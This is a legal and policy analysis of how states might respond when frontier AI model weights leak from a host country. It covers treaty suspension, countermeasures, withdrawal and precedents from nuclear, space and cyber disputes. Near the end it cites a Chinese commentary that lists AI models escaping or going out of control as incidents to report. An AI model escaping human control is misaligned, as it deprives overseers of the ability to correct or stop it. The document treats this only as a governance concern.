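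The existing systems offer only indirect evidence on whether penalties discourage states from reporting their own breaches. Israel reported its own breach to the ozone treaty's committee, which mostly helps states comply, while Iran cut back cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after its board had condemned it. This fits the worry that penalties discourage openness, but the two cases differ in almost every other way. Parties to the ozone treaty also report their figures every year, so a breach is likely to come out anyway, whereas the theft of model weights may never become known. American aviation offers a closer parallel, because a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. Those reports are confidential, however, and a government could hardly keep its report confidential while warning the world about a leak.

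There is also a good argument for enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties tended to work better if they dealt with trade or finance and included a means of enforcement. A committee that could only offer help would also have little effect on a rich host state that knew how to fix its security but had decided not to spend the money.

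It would probably be better to penalise security failures that inspectors can see before a theft and to go easier on leaks that a state reports. A government that left a serious audit finding open past the deadline would lose a benefit such as easy access to chips, whether or not anyone had stolen the weights. Its liability for a theft would be capped if it reported the theft within 72 hours, but not if it hid it. The cap would somewhat weaken the incentive to prevent leaks, so the penalty for ignoring an audit would have to be substantial.

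Employees who report violations could make concealment riskier. Article X of the MIRI draft forbids retaliation against them, cancels non-disclosure agreements that would silence them, and obliges parties to offer them asylum. If such protection raised the chance of discovery from 25% to 60%, the expected cost of hiding the theft would rise from $45 million to $108 million. But the protection covers only people who report violations of the agreement or serious risks of human extinction. Unless the treaty made poor weight security a violation, an engineer who revealed an ordinary leak might not qualify.

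## Suspending or ending cooperation

Governments that no longer trust the host state can stop sharing with it. If no treaty obliges them to share, they need no legal justification. If one does, they may be able to suspend or end the treaty because the host state broke it. Stopping cooperation is mainly useful for pressuring the host state and protecting what its partners would otherwise have sent it next. It would not pay for the damaged hospitals, but it would not cancel the claim either.

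The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China and Russia are parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and India never joined. However, courts apply much of it to all states as customary law.

### What counts as a material breach

Article 60 allows suspension or termination only for a material breach. A state commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without a right to do so, or if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Filing a report late would rarely qualify. But if the treaty's purpose were to keep frontier weights secure, a duty to act on serious audit findings would very probably be essential to that purpose.

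The host state might still argue that its breach had not defeated the treaty's purpose. In 2015 Croatia announced that it was ending an arbitration agreement with Slovenia, after the press published recordings of Slovenia's chosen arbitrator secretly discussing the case with a Slovenian official. The tribunal found that Slovenia had broken the agreement. But it held that Croatia could not end the agreement, because new arbitrators had joined and the tribunal could still decide the border dispute fairly. A host state that had fixed its data centre's security could make a similar argument about the models it still guards.

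Article 60 covers only the treaty that the host state has broken. If the leak violates a weight-security treaty, the injured state cannot use Article 60 to suspend a separate data treaty that the host state has complied with. It would have to justify that suspension as a countermeasure.

The Convention gives different rights to different parties:

| Type of treaty | Who may act | What they may do |
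|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | The other party | Suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part |
| Multilateral | All the other parties, if they agree unanimously | Suspend or end it, either with the host state alone or among all the parties |
| Multilateral | A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend it between itself and the host state |
| Multilateral, where one party's breach radically changes every party's position | Any party except the host state | Suspend its own performance towards everyone |

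The state with the damaged hospitals could use the third row. The last row resembles the rule in Article 42 of the ILC Articles, and it would be dangerous in a treaty about weights. Under it, if 20 states promised to guard their most capable models and one let a model leak, each of the other 19 could stop guarding its own. That makes sense for disarmament, but relaxing security over AI models protects nobody. A treaty's own rules on breach override Article 60, so the drafters could exclude this right.

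### Notice, and how suspension differs from a countermeasure

A state that relies on Article 60 must follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing of its claim, the step it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months unless the case is especially urgent. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If the host state objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. If they reach no solution within 12 months of the objection, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation under Article 66, which produces a non-binding report.

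An injured state that gave notice on 1 March could therefore suspend the treaty on 1 June at the earliest, and the dispute could continue well into the following year. Some of the steps probably do not bind states outside the Convention, but those states should still give reasonable notice. In the Danube dams case, the ICJ found that Hungary's termination of a treaty on six days' notice was premature.

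A suspension and a countermeasure can look the same in practice, since either way a government stops sending data or admitting inspectors. Legally, a valid suspension temporarily releases the government from the obligation, whereas a countermeasure only excuses the failure to perform it. A countermeasure can respond to a lesser breach than Article 60 requires, but it is always temporary, while Article 60 also allows the other party to a bilateral treaty to end it permanently.

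Retorsion requires no notice, so a government that never promised to share its threat reports can stop sharing them immediately. Taking away a party's vote in a treaty body, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did with Syria, is a different measure because the other members continue to perform their own duties.

### India and the Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the use of three western ones. India may build certain hydroelectric plants on the western rivers. The treaty secures water for 80% of Pakistan's farms, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026).

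On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" with immediate effect, until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. In a letter to Pakistan, India also cited population growth, the need for clean energy and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. Pakistan replied that "abeyance" was not a term of international law. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) notes that India's statements invoked neither the Vienna Convention's rules on suspension nor the law of countermeasures.

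Pakistan had begun a case before this court, a panel of five lawyers and engineers, in 2016 over two Indian hydroelectric plants. India refuses to take part because it says the World Bank set up the panel in breach of the treaty. In June 2025 the panel held unanimously that India's announcement did not affect its power to continue the case. By its terms, the treaty stays in force until the two governments end it by another treaty, and it has no provision for either of them to suspend it alone. The panel left open whether general international law might justify a suspension.

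It answered that question on 31 August 2026. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the panel took India's arguments from its letters and public statements and rejected all of them:

- Sovereignty gives a state no right to suspend a treaty on its own.
- Pakistan had not committed a material breach by declining to renegotiate, because the treaty did not oblige it to, and the record in any case showed some willingness to talk.
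- Pakistan's objections to Indian dams were not a breach either, because the treaty gave it a procedure for making them.
- Even if the allegation of terrorism was true, it would not be a material breach of a treaty about the use of rivers.
- The changes India cited, such as population growth and climate change, were foreseeable, not central to the original bargain, or too small in their effect on India's duties.
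- India and Pakistan were not in an armed conflict at the time, and this kind of treaty would continue during one anyway.
- The suspension did not qualify as a countermeasure, partly because it would prevent the parties from resuming the treaty and would disable its procedures for settling disputes.

The finding on terrorism would matter most after a leak of model weights. A leak does not breach a government's other treaties with the host state just because the government considers it far more serious than anything those treaties cover.

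The panel also ordered India not to pour concrete above set levels for the dam wall and power intake of the Ratle plant. The order runs until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on the design, which should happen by July 2027. The panel reasoned that reinforced concrete would be very hard to remove later.

India rejected the award and said it would have no effect on its projects. *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026) reports that India has also stopped sharing the water data the treaty requires. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) describes the treaty as legally in force but increasingly dysfunctional. On 20 November 2026, India's foreign ministry said there was "absolutely no change" in its position (*With Pak minister at SCO, India says its IWT position unchanged*, The Hitavada, 2026). Two days later, a visiting Pakistani minister offered to discuss the treaty if India issued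 an invitation (*Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

Geography has limited the practical damage so far. Analysts quoted in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (Krishnan, 2026) say India cannot simply stop the western rivers from flowing, because the storage and canals it would need could take years or decades to build. But it could stop sending data at once. Most AI cooperation, like the data sharing, could be stopped quickly. A government could cut off model access or threat reports within hours, long before any tribunal met, and a later ruling could not restore the warnings a partner had missed.

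### Suspending a treaty does not remove the tribunal

India had made a related argument half a century earlier. In February 1971 it barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore. Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. India answered that the relevant aviation treaties no longer applied between the two countries, so the Council had no power to hear the complaint.

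The ICJ rejected that argument in 1972. It reasoned that if a state could defeat a jurisdiction clause merely by alleging that the treaty had ended, every such clause would become "potentially a dead letter". One purpose of the clause may be to let judges decide whether the suspension was valid. The Court used the same reasoning to reject Pakistan's objection that India could not appeal under treaties India itself had declared inoperative.

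The Court of Arbitration relied on this ruling in 2025, along with a rule that later events do not remove jurisdiction a tribunal had when the case began. The ICAO ruling gives a claimant somewhat more protection than that rule, because India had closed its airspace before Pakistan complained. Neither would protect a claim filed after the jurisdiction clause had validly ended. An injured state that expects the host state to leave a treaty should therefore file before the withdrawal takes effect.

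### New START stopped working before it expired

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons.

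New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice but did not mention suspension. The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. By June 2023 it had stopped sending Russia routine data and notifications about US missiles and had revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, describing these steps as reversible countermeasures. The two governments gave different legal explanations for much the same conduct, and the treaty's system of checks stopped working. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, neither side had inspected the other for almost six years.

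Each side could still watch the other's missile silos and submarine bases by satellite. A treaty on model weights would have no equivalent way to check compliance, because satellites can't show how well a developer guards a file. If a host state suspended audits, the other parties would soon know very little about its security, even if it promised to keep to every other rule.

### Agreements that make security a condition

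Governments can avoid much of the argument over material breach by making security a condition of cooperation from the start. The United States has done this in several fields.

| Arrangement | What can stop cooperation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US civil nuclear agreements | A nuclear test, or ending or materially violating international safeguards | The US president, who can waive the cut-off subject to review by Congress |
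| Agreements on classified information | Usually any loss of confidence, since the owner need not share anything | The government that owns the information |
| AI chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Failure to meet the security and reporting conditions, or a change of US policy | The US Commerce Department |

The Atomic Energy Act requires a country that wants American nuclear technology to guarantee adequate physical security for it. The triggers in the table, which apply to countries without recognised nuclear weapons, do not include poor physical security, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers physical security before it licenses an export of nuclear material. Cooperation agreements also let the United States demand its material and equipment back after some violations. That remedy would be nearly useless for weights, because a government could return a file and keep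 a copy.

Agreements on classified information come closer to imposing a duty to secure weights. The recipient typically promises to protect the information about as strictly as the owner does, not to pass it on without consent, and to report and investigate any loss. In the invented case, a government that had shared its own model with the host state under such an agreement could stop sending new versions without proving a breach.

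This freedom also lets states use the agreements as leverage in unrelated disputes. In August 2019 South Korea announced that it would end its military intelligence agreement with Japan after Japan tightened export controls. South Korea put the decision on hold in November, hours before the agreement would have lapsed.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip exports to two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. American export rules allow the department to revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. This gives Washington far more freedom than Article 60 would, but leaves the buyer with little certainty that its licence will last.

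Revoking a licence stops future deliveries but does not switch off chips that have already arrived. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a second processor on each AI chip that could do so by enforcing agreed rules, possibly through an operating licence. They warn that if one group of countries designed this processor for another, the first group might use hidden flaws to restrict the second's chips in unexpected ways. They suggest that rivals could design the system together, or pass every instruction through two processors, one from each side. A buyer that had seen the US government revoke licences without notice would probably insist on a safeguard of this kind.

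### What could partners withhold after a leak?

Whether suspending cooperation would work depends on what the host state needs from others. If the host state is the United States, most of its partners have little to withhold. American companies design most of the leading AI chips and own many of the best models, so a country that boycotted them would suffer more than the United States would. Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them, have more leverage, but both depend on the United States for their security.

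A host state that runs imported chips and houses a foreign developer's weights would lose the most from a cut-off. A supplier could stop deliveries and persuade the developer to move its models elsewhere. Yet the state's security may be no worse than that of a larger power. China falls in between, since it has strong developers of its own but still wants foreign chips.

The main benefits also differ in how quickly a cut-off would be felt and whom it would hurt:

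- **Chips.** Existing data centres would keep running, so the effect would build slowly, mostly on the next generation of models. Over time the host state would have more reason to make its own.
- **Model access.** A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a country almost immediately. But the host state's hospitals might be using that model to find flaws in their computer systems.
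- **Shared evaluations.** Government institutes test models for dangerous abilities and can exchange the results. If partners stopped, the host state would know less about what its stolen model could do, but they might lose access to its developers' unreleased models.
- **Threat intelligence.** Warnings about the gang's methods could prevent another theft. Withholding them would punish the host state by making the original problem worse.

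A partner that wanted to limit the damage would first stop sending its own weights and the chips for training new models, but would keep sharing threat warnings for as long as it could.

### When a cut-off encourages theft

Withholding model access can also give a government a reason to steal. Suppose a government gets $500 million a year in benefits from a foreign model and pays $400 million for it, a net gain of $100 million. Stealing the model would cost $250 million, including likely retaliation, and have a 60% chance of success, for an expected gain of $50 million. The government therefore does better by paying, but if the supplier cuts off access, theft becomes its best option.

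If the supplier instead left an older model available that was worth a net $60 million a year, paying would again be the better choice. These figures are invented, governments also steal models they could buy, and a stolen copy loses value as newer models appear. Even so, the example suggests that a partial suspension with a clear route back would be safer than a complete, indefinite one. However, continued access would let the customer keep distilling the model.

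Hardware controls would not fully solve this. Aarne and Petrie point out that training a large model in secret would require tampering with many controlled chips, while taking a powerful model out of the system might require tampering with only one. They suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand. By their formula, that would give a 63% chance of catching at least one device if 1,000 were compromised, but only a 0.1% chance if just one were.

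### Leaving the treaty

A host state facing an adverse finding may prefer to withdraw from the treaty. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave in whatever way the treaty allows. If the treaty says nothing about withdrawal, a state can generally leave only if the parties intended that or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give 12 months' notice. Under Article 70, unless the treaty says otherwise, a host state that withdrew after the leak would still owe whatever it owed before withdrawing, including for earlier breaches.

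North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what a weak exit clause can allow. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two sites they suspected held nuclear waste. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and argued that it needed to give only one more day of notice.

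Many governments disputed that calculation, but the parties never formally settled whether North Korea had left. The Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal only after it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The treaty had not required North Korea to give up the reactor and other equipment it had acquired as a member.

The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent a repeat. Article XV also lets a state leave over extraordinary events, but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the state must help the other parties ensure that it can't build dangerous AI afterwards, either by handing over its large chip clusters and chip-making capacity or by making them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the others could still take Protective Actions against it, including military strikes.

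These terms are so strict that they might discourage states from joining, and a government determined to leave might not honour them. They would also be hard to enforce against the United States or China, since the agreement depends on both. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but they cannot prove that a departing state has deleted every copy of a model's weights. Running an existing model also takes far fewer chips than training one.

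A weight-security treaty could set more modest conditions on withdrawal. It could require a final audit during the notice period and the return of any foreign developer's models to that developer's control, and keep the arbitration clause in force for leaks from before the state left. In the invented case, the host state could then escape future audits by withdrawing, but it would still have to answer the claim over the hospitals.

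## How major powers have dealt with comparable failures

Major powers have sometimes paid for damage they caused abroad, but seldom for failing to keep something dangerous secure. The closest precedent for a leak of model weights is the loss of hacking tools by the US National Security Agency (NSA). North Korean and Russian hackers later used those tools in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, yet no state appears to have claimed compensation from the United States.

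Of the seven cases below, only two ended in payment:

| Case | Harm | Legal claim | Response | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tools leak, 2016–17 | Disruption to hospitals and companies in many countries | None known against the United States | Sanctions and criminal charges against the attackers | None |
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | Radioactive debris in northern Canada | C$6.04 million, under a treaty | Negotiation | C$3 million |
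| Chernobyl, 1986 | Contaminated farmland across Europe | None | New treaties and, later, foreign aid | None to other states |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Three deaths and a wrecked embassy | Demand for compensation, but no court case | Apology, suspended talks, then negotiation | $32.5 million to China, $2.87 million to the United States |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Stolen business secrets | None | Threat of sanctions, then a political promise | None |
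| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Break-ins at email servers worldwide | None | Joint public accusations | None |
| Alleged copying of AI models, 2026 | Imitation of American models | None known | Threat of sanctions, chip controls and talks | None known |

### The NSA's lost hacking tools

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that security researchers traced to the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools, and the US government has never officially confirmed that they were its own. The group released the most damaging tool, EternalBlue, in April 2017. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and let an attack spread between computers without anyone clicking on a link.

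The WannaCry ransomware attack followed in May. Just Security's *WannaCry and the International Law of Cyberspace* reports that it locked between 230,000 and 300,000 computers in more than 150 countries and demanded $300 to unlock each one. England's National Health Service was hit hardest. The attack affected at least 81 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and 603 primary care facilities. Staff could not open patient records, and hospitals cancelled appointments and some operations. The British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. WannaCry resembled the attack in the invented case but was smaller.

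In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue and another of the leaked tools in an attack called NotPetya. They spread it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, but it soon reached companies in other countries, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

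Governments pursued the attackers. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and Russia for NotPetya two months later. Both accused governments denied involvement. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer and, later, six Russian officers, and both the United States and the EU imposed sanctions. But when the United States and Britain blamed North Korea, neither said that WannaCry had broken international law, as a Just Security article pointed out.

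President Putin came closest to making an official complaint against the United States. Three days after WannaCry began, he cited Microsoft in saying that American intelligence services were the original source of the virus, and he called for political talks. Russia did not bring a legal claim, and its own military used the leaked NSA tools the next month. Tom Bossert, then the US homeland security adviser, replied that the NSA had not built a ransomware tool and that the people who had built one were to blame.

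### Why nobody claimed against the United States

A legal claim would have been difficult. CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* analyses a hypothetical case in which a state's hacking tools leak and another state's military uses them for ransomware. It concludes that the state that lost the tools would probably not have breached due diligence, even if due diligence is binding in cyberspace.

A claimant must meet all six conditions in the analysis. One is that the harmful acts would have been unlawful if the careless state had carried them out itself. CCDCOE finds no general rule against a state passing its hacking tools to others, so it is hard to see how losing them could be unlawful. Another condition is that the harm came from or through the state's territory or infrastructure, but the state no longer had sole control of the tools by the time of the attack. The leak was also only a remote cause of the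 damage, because somebody else had to decide to use the tools. The claimant would do better on the remaining points, because the state knew about the leak and could have reduced the damage by telling software companies which flaws the tools exploited.

The United States could defend itself on that last point. According to press reports, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, two months before WannaCry. Many victims had not installed it, and under Article 39 of the ILC Articles, the United States could have asked a tribunal to reduce any compensation for that reason. The Wire, an Indian news site, argued at the time that UN cyber norms were far too weak to hold the United States responsible. The norms cover attacks that a state knowingly conducts or supports, and the United States had done neither.

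A treaty on weight security would remove the first of these obstacles by obliging the host state to guard the weights, but it would not solve the problem of causation. The defence about patches would be weaker for weights. Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, making the tool useless against any patched computer, but no single patch would stop a stolen model, which could keep finding new flaws.

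Politics probably discouraged claims too. Britain had the most obvious complaint, but it relies heavily on the NSA for intelligence. Other governments have their own stockpiles of undisclosed software flaws and would not want a rule that made them pay for losing one. In November 2017 the White House published its procedure for deciding when to tell companies about flaws. A lawyer might call that a modest guarantee of non-repetition, but the United States did not present it as an obligation.

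### A Soviet reactor in the Canadian north

Canada had a much easier case in 1978, when the Soviet surveillance satellite Cosmos 954 fell out of orbit and scattered pieces of its nuclear reactor over a huge area of the country's north. Canada, with American help, searched until October for the debris, some of which was dangerously radioactive.

The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70. It left out costs it would have had anyway, such as the normal pay of the soldiers who took part. A government that had spent months tracing a stolen model could likewise claim only its additional costs.

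Canada and the Soviet Union both belonged to the Space Liability Convention, under which a state that launches an object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. Canada therefore did not have to show that Soviet engineers had designed the reactor badly. That would have been hard because, by Canada's account, the Soviet government had not answered its questions about the reactor promptly or fully. The main legal doubt was whether "damage" included the cost of cleaning up land where almost nobody lived.

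Canada presented its claim in January 1979, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just over a fifth of Canada's full costs. The two governments never needed a claims commission, though the prospect of one may have helped them settle.

The Soviet satellite case is the best precedent for an injured state, but it depends on strict liability, which nobody has adopted for AI. Strict liability would make claims over leaked weights much simpler than a duty of reasonable care would, but states with many frontier developers would be less likely to accept it for that reason. The Soviet Union also could not plausibly deny that the satellite was its own.

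### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Fallout contaminated pasture and food across much of Europe. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. Sweden destroyed large quantities of reindeer meat, and West Germany compensated its farmers.

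Britain and Sweden reserved the right to claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, but no state made a claim. There were good legal reasons not to. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main treaties on nuclear liability and did not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction. A claim under the customary duty to prevent harm would have required proof of carelessness. The evidence for that was strong, but governments would also have argued about the size of the loss. Much of the loss came from restrictions that the affected countries had imposed themselves, and the Soviet Union said that some were unnecessary. Countries had also set different limits for radiation in food, which made it harder to say which precautions were reasonable.

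Some potential claimants had reactors of their own and may have worried about setting a precedent. They also wanted the Soviet Union to tell them what had gone wrong, and a lawsuit might have discouraged it from doing so. States that host AI developers could have similar reasons not to sue over a leak in another country.

After Chernobyl, governments wrote new rules instead of claiming compensation. By September 1986 they had adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance, neither of which compensated anyone for the accident. The notification convention made reports about nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and governments might similarly want to exempt military AI models from a duty to report leaks.

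After the Soviet Union broke up, more than 40 countries and other donors helped Ukraine pay to contain the damaged Chernobyl reactor, including by building a steel shelter that cost about €1.5 billion. Some of those countries had themselves suffered from the fallout. This was a reasonable way to help Ukraine, which was poor and had inherited the problem. Other governments would have less reason to pay for better security at an American or Chinese data centre.

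### The embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 other people. The United States said the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply office but had the wrong address, an explanation China found unconvincing.

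China demanded an apology, a full investigation, publication of the results and punishment of those responsible. It suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control. President Clinton apologised, and an American envoy went to Beijing in June to explain the mistake. The following April, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China thus obtained, without going to court, much of what Article 37 calls satisfaction.

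The United States and China agreed on payments in two stages. In July 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the people killed and injured. American officials described it as a voluntary humanitarian payment that acknowledged no legal liability, while China called it compensation. In December the United States agreed to seek $28 million from Congress for the damage to the embassy. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that angry crowds had done to American diplomatic buildings in China.

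China's smaller payment is more relevant to a leak of weights, because private protesters had damaged the American buildings in China, whereas the United States had itself bombed the Chinese embassy. China's fault, like the host state's in the invented case, was failing to protect something from others. But China owed that protection under a clear and nearly universal treaty, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, and it was settling a dispute in which it would receive more than 11 times as much as it paid.

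Both governments had other reasons to settle. In November 1999, a month before the second agreement, they concluded a deal on China's entry to the World Trade Organization. It would be hard to show that one negotiation affected the other, but neither side can have wanted the embassy dispute to continue indefinitely.

### Two accusations of Chinese hacking

The cyber disputes of 2015 and 2021 concerned theft and break-ins, not a host state's poor security, so they are most useful for the version of the hypothetical case in which a foreign intelligence service steals the weights.

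American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers stole secrets from US companies, and in 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese officers. In April 2015, President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and by late August newspapers reported that the US government was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. China sent a senior official to negotiate before President Xi's visit to Washington in September. On 25 September, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage.

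This was a political promise and included no compensation for earlier thefts. The governments also set up a hotline and agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, including the theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had discovered that spring. Read literally, it would cover an intelligence service that stole a company's weights to help its own country's developers, but not one that stole them to assess military risks.

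The security firm FireEye found that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than five in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, before China's promise, and the criminal charges, a reorganisation of China's armed forces and better concealment could all have contributed. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. China probably made the promise because of the threat of sanctions, but how far the promise changed its behaviour is much less clear.

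In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program. Britain estimated that the attack affected more than 250,000 servers worldwide. In July the United States, Britain, several other countries, the EU and NATO issued coordinated statements. The United States and Britain blamed hackers working for or backed by the Chinese state. The EU more cautiously said that the activity came from Chinese territory, and urged China to take feasible steps to investigate and stop it. The EU's statement resembles a due diligence complaint, although the EU based it on the UN's non-binding norms.

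China denied responsibility and accused the United States of being the world's largest source of cyberattacks. The United States imposed no sanctions on China over the attack, and nobody claimed compensation. But in April 2021 the FBI obtained a court's permission to remove programs that the hackers had left on hundreds of computers in the United States. A government could similarly delete stolen weights from computers on its own territory without raising the problems about foreign servers.

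### The 2026 dispute over copied models

In the most recent dispute, the United States accused Chinese companies of distilling frontier AI models, which means training their own models on those models' answers. Even perfect security for the weights would not have stopped this, because distillation does not involve stealing them.

In July 2026 the United States threatened sanctions over the alleged copying. On 8 September the NSA and other US agencies published an advisory about six Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) answered reporters' questions about the advisory the next day. China denied the accusation and made one of its own against the United States.

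However, the two governments were already negotiating. On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington for a state visit, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that at the end of the visit the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

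These commitments were fairly loose. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments' published accounts also differed slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House as expecting the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council as expecting it "in November". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

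US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel through which the US and China could each send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving their own models. Such incidents could well include a theft of weights, but neither government has said publicly whether that would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

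玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November AI talks between China and the United States settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for some consequence for a government that failed to report. That would partly resemble a remedy, but only for the failure to report. The commentary's examples were models that escape or go out of control, so it is unclear whether the proposal was meant to cover theft.

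#### Chip controls and the November talks

On 16 November, while the United States was preparing for the talks, its Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the rule on remote access from 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

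If no trade rule entitles China to the chips, withholding them is retorsion. The United States has restricted chip exports to China for years, largely for military reasons, so this is not simply punishment for distillation. Its effect is uncertain. Bessent told reporters that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy with a licence, because it wanted to build its own supply. That suggests a refusal to sell has less effect on a country already trying to do without the product, though the remote access rule may hurt more.

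It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place, and neither government appears to have announced that it did. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen on testing methods and a direct alert channel. After the summit, Bessent described an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, but AsiaOne's account of his remarks does not mention a separate AI dialogue. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

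Abiri also notes that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Weight security would fit into that discussion. For now, there is no sign that either government has framed its complaints as a claim under the law of state responsibility. Both have reasons to avoid a serious break. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

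### Would reputation restrain a great power?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how states might relax or end a hypothetical treaty between China and the NATO countries that limited the computing power used to train AI models. Finke assumes that members could not shut down one another's AI projects, and that great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. This is deliberately pessimistic, since Finke hopes that states will build hardware that allows real enforcement.

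Past cases suggest that reputation alone would be a weak restraint. The loss of the NSA's tools embarrassed the United States, but its allies kept sharing intelligence with it. Finke's survey of treaties also supports this. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by that September. When so many governments are late, lateness does little harm to any one government's reputation.

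Other states also have to know about a violation before it can harm the violator's reputation. The Soviet government could not hide Chernobyl for long, because the radiation reached Swedish detectors. A stolen model might circulate for months before anyone recognised it, and the host state could have a reason to keep quiet, both to protect its reputation and to avoid heavy penalties.

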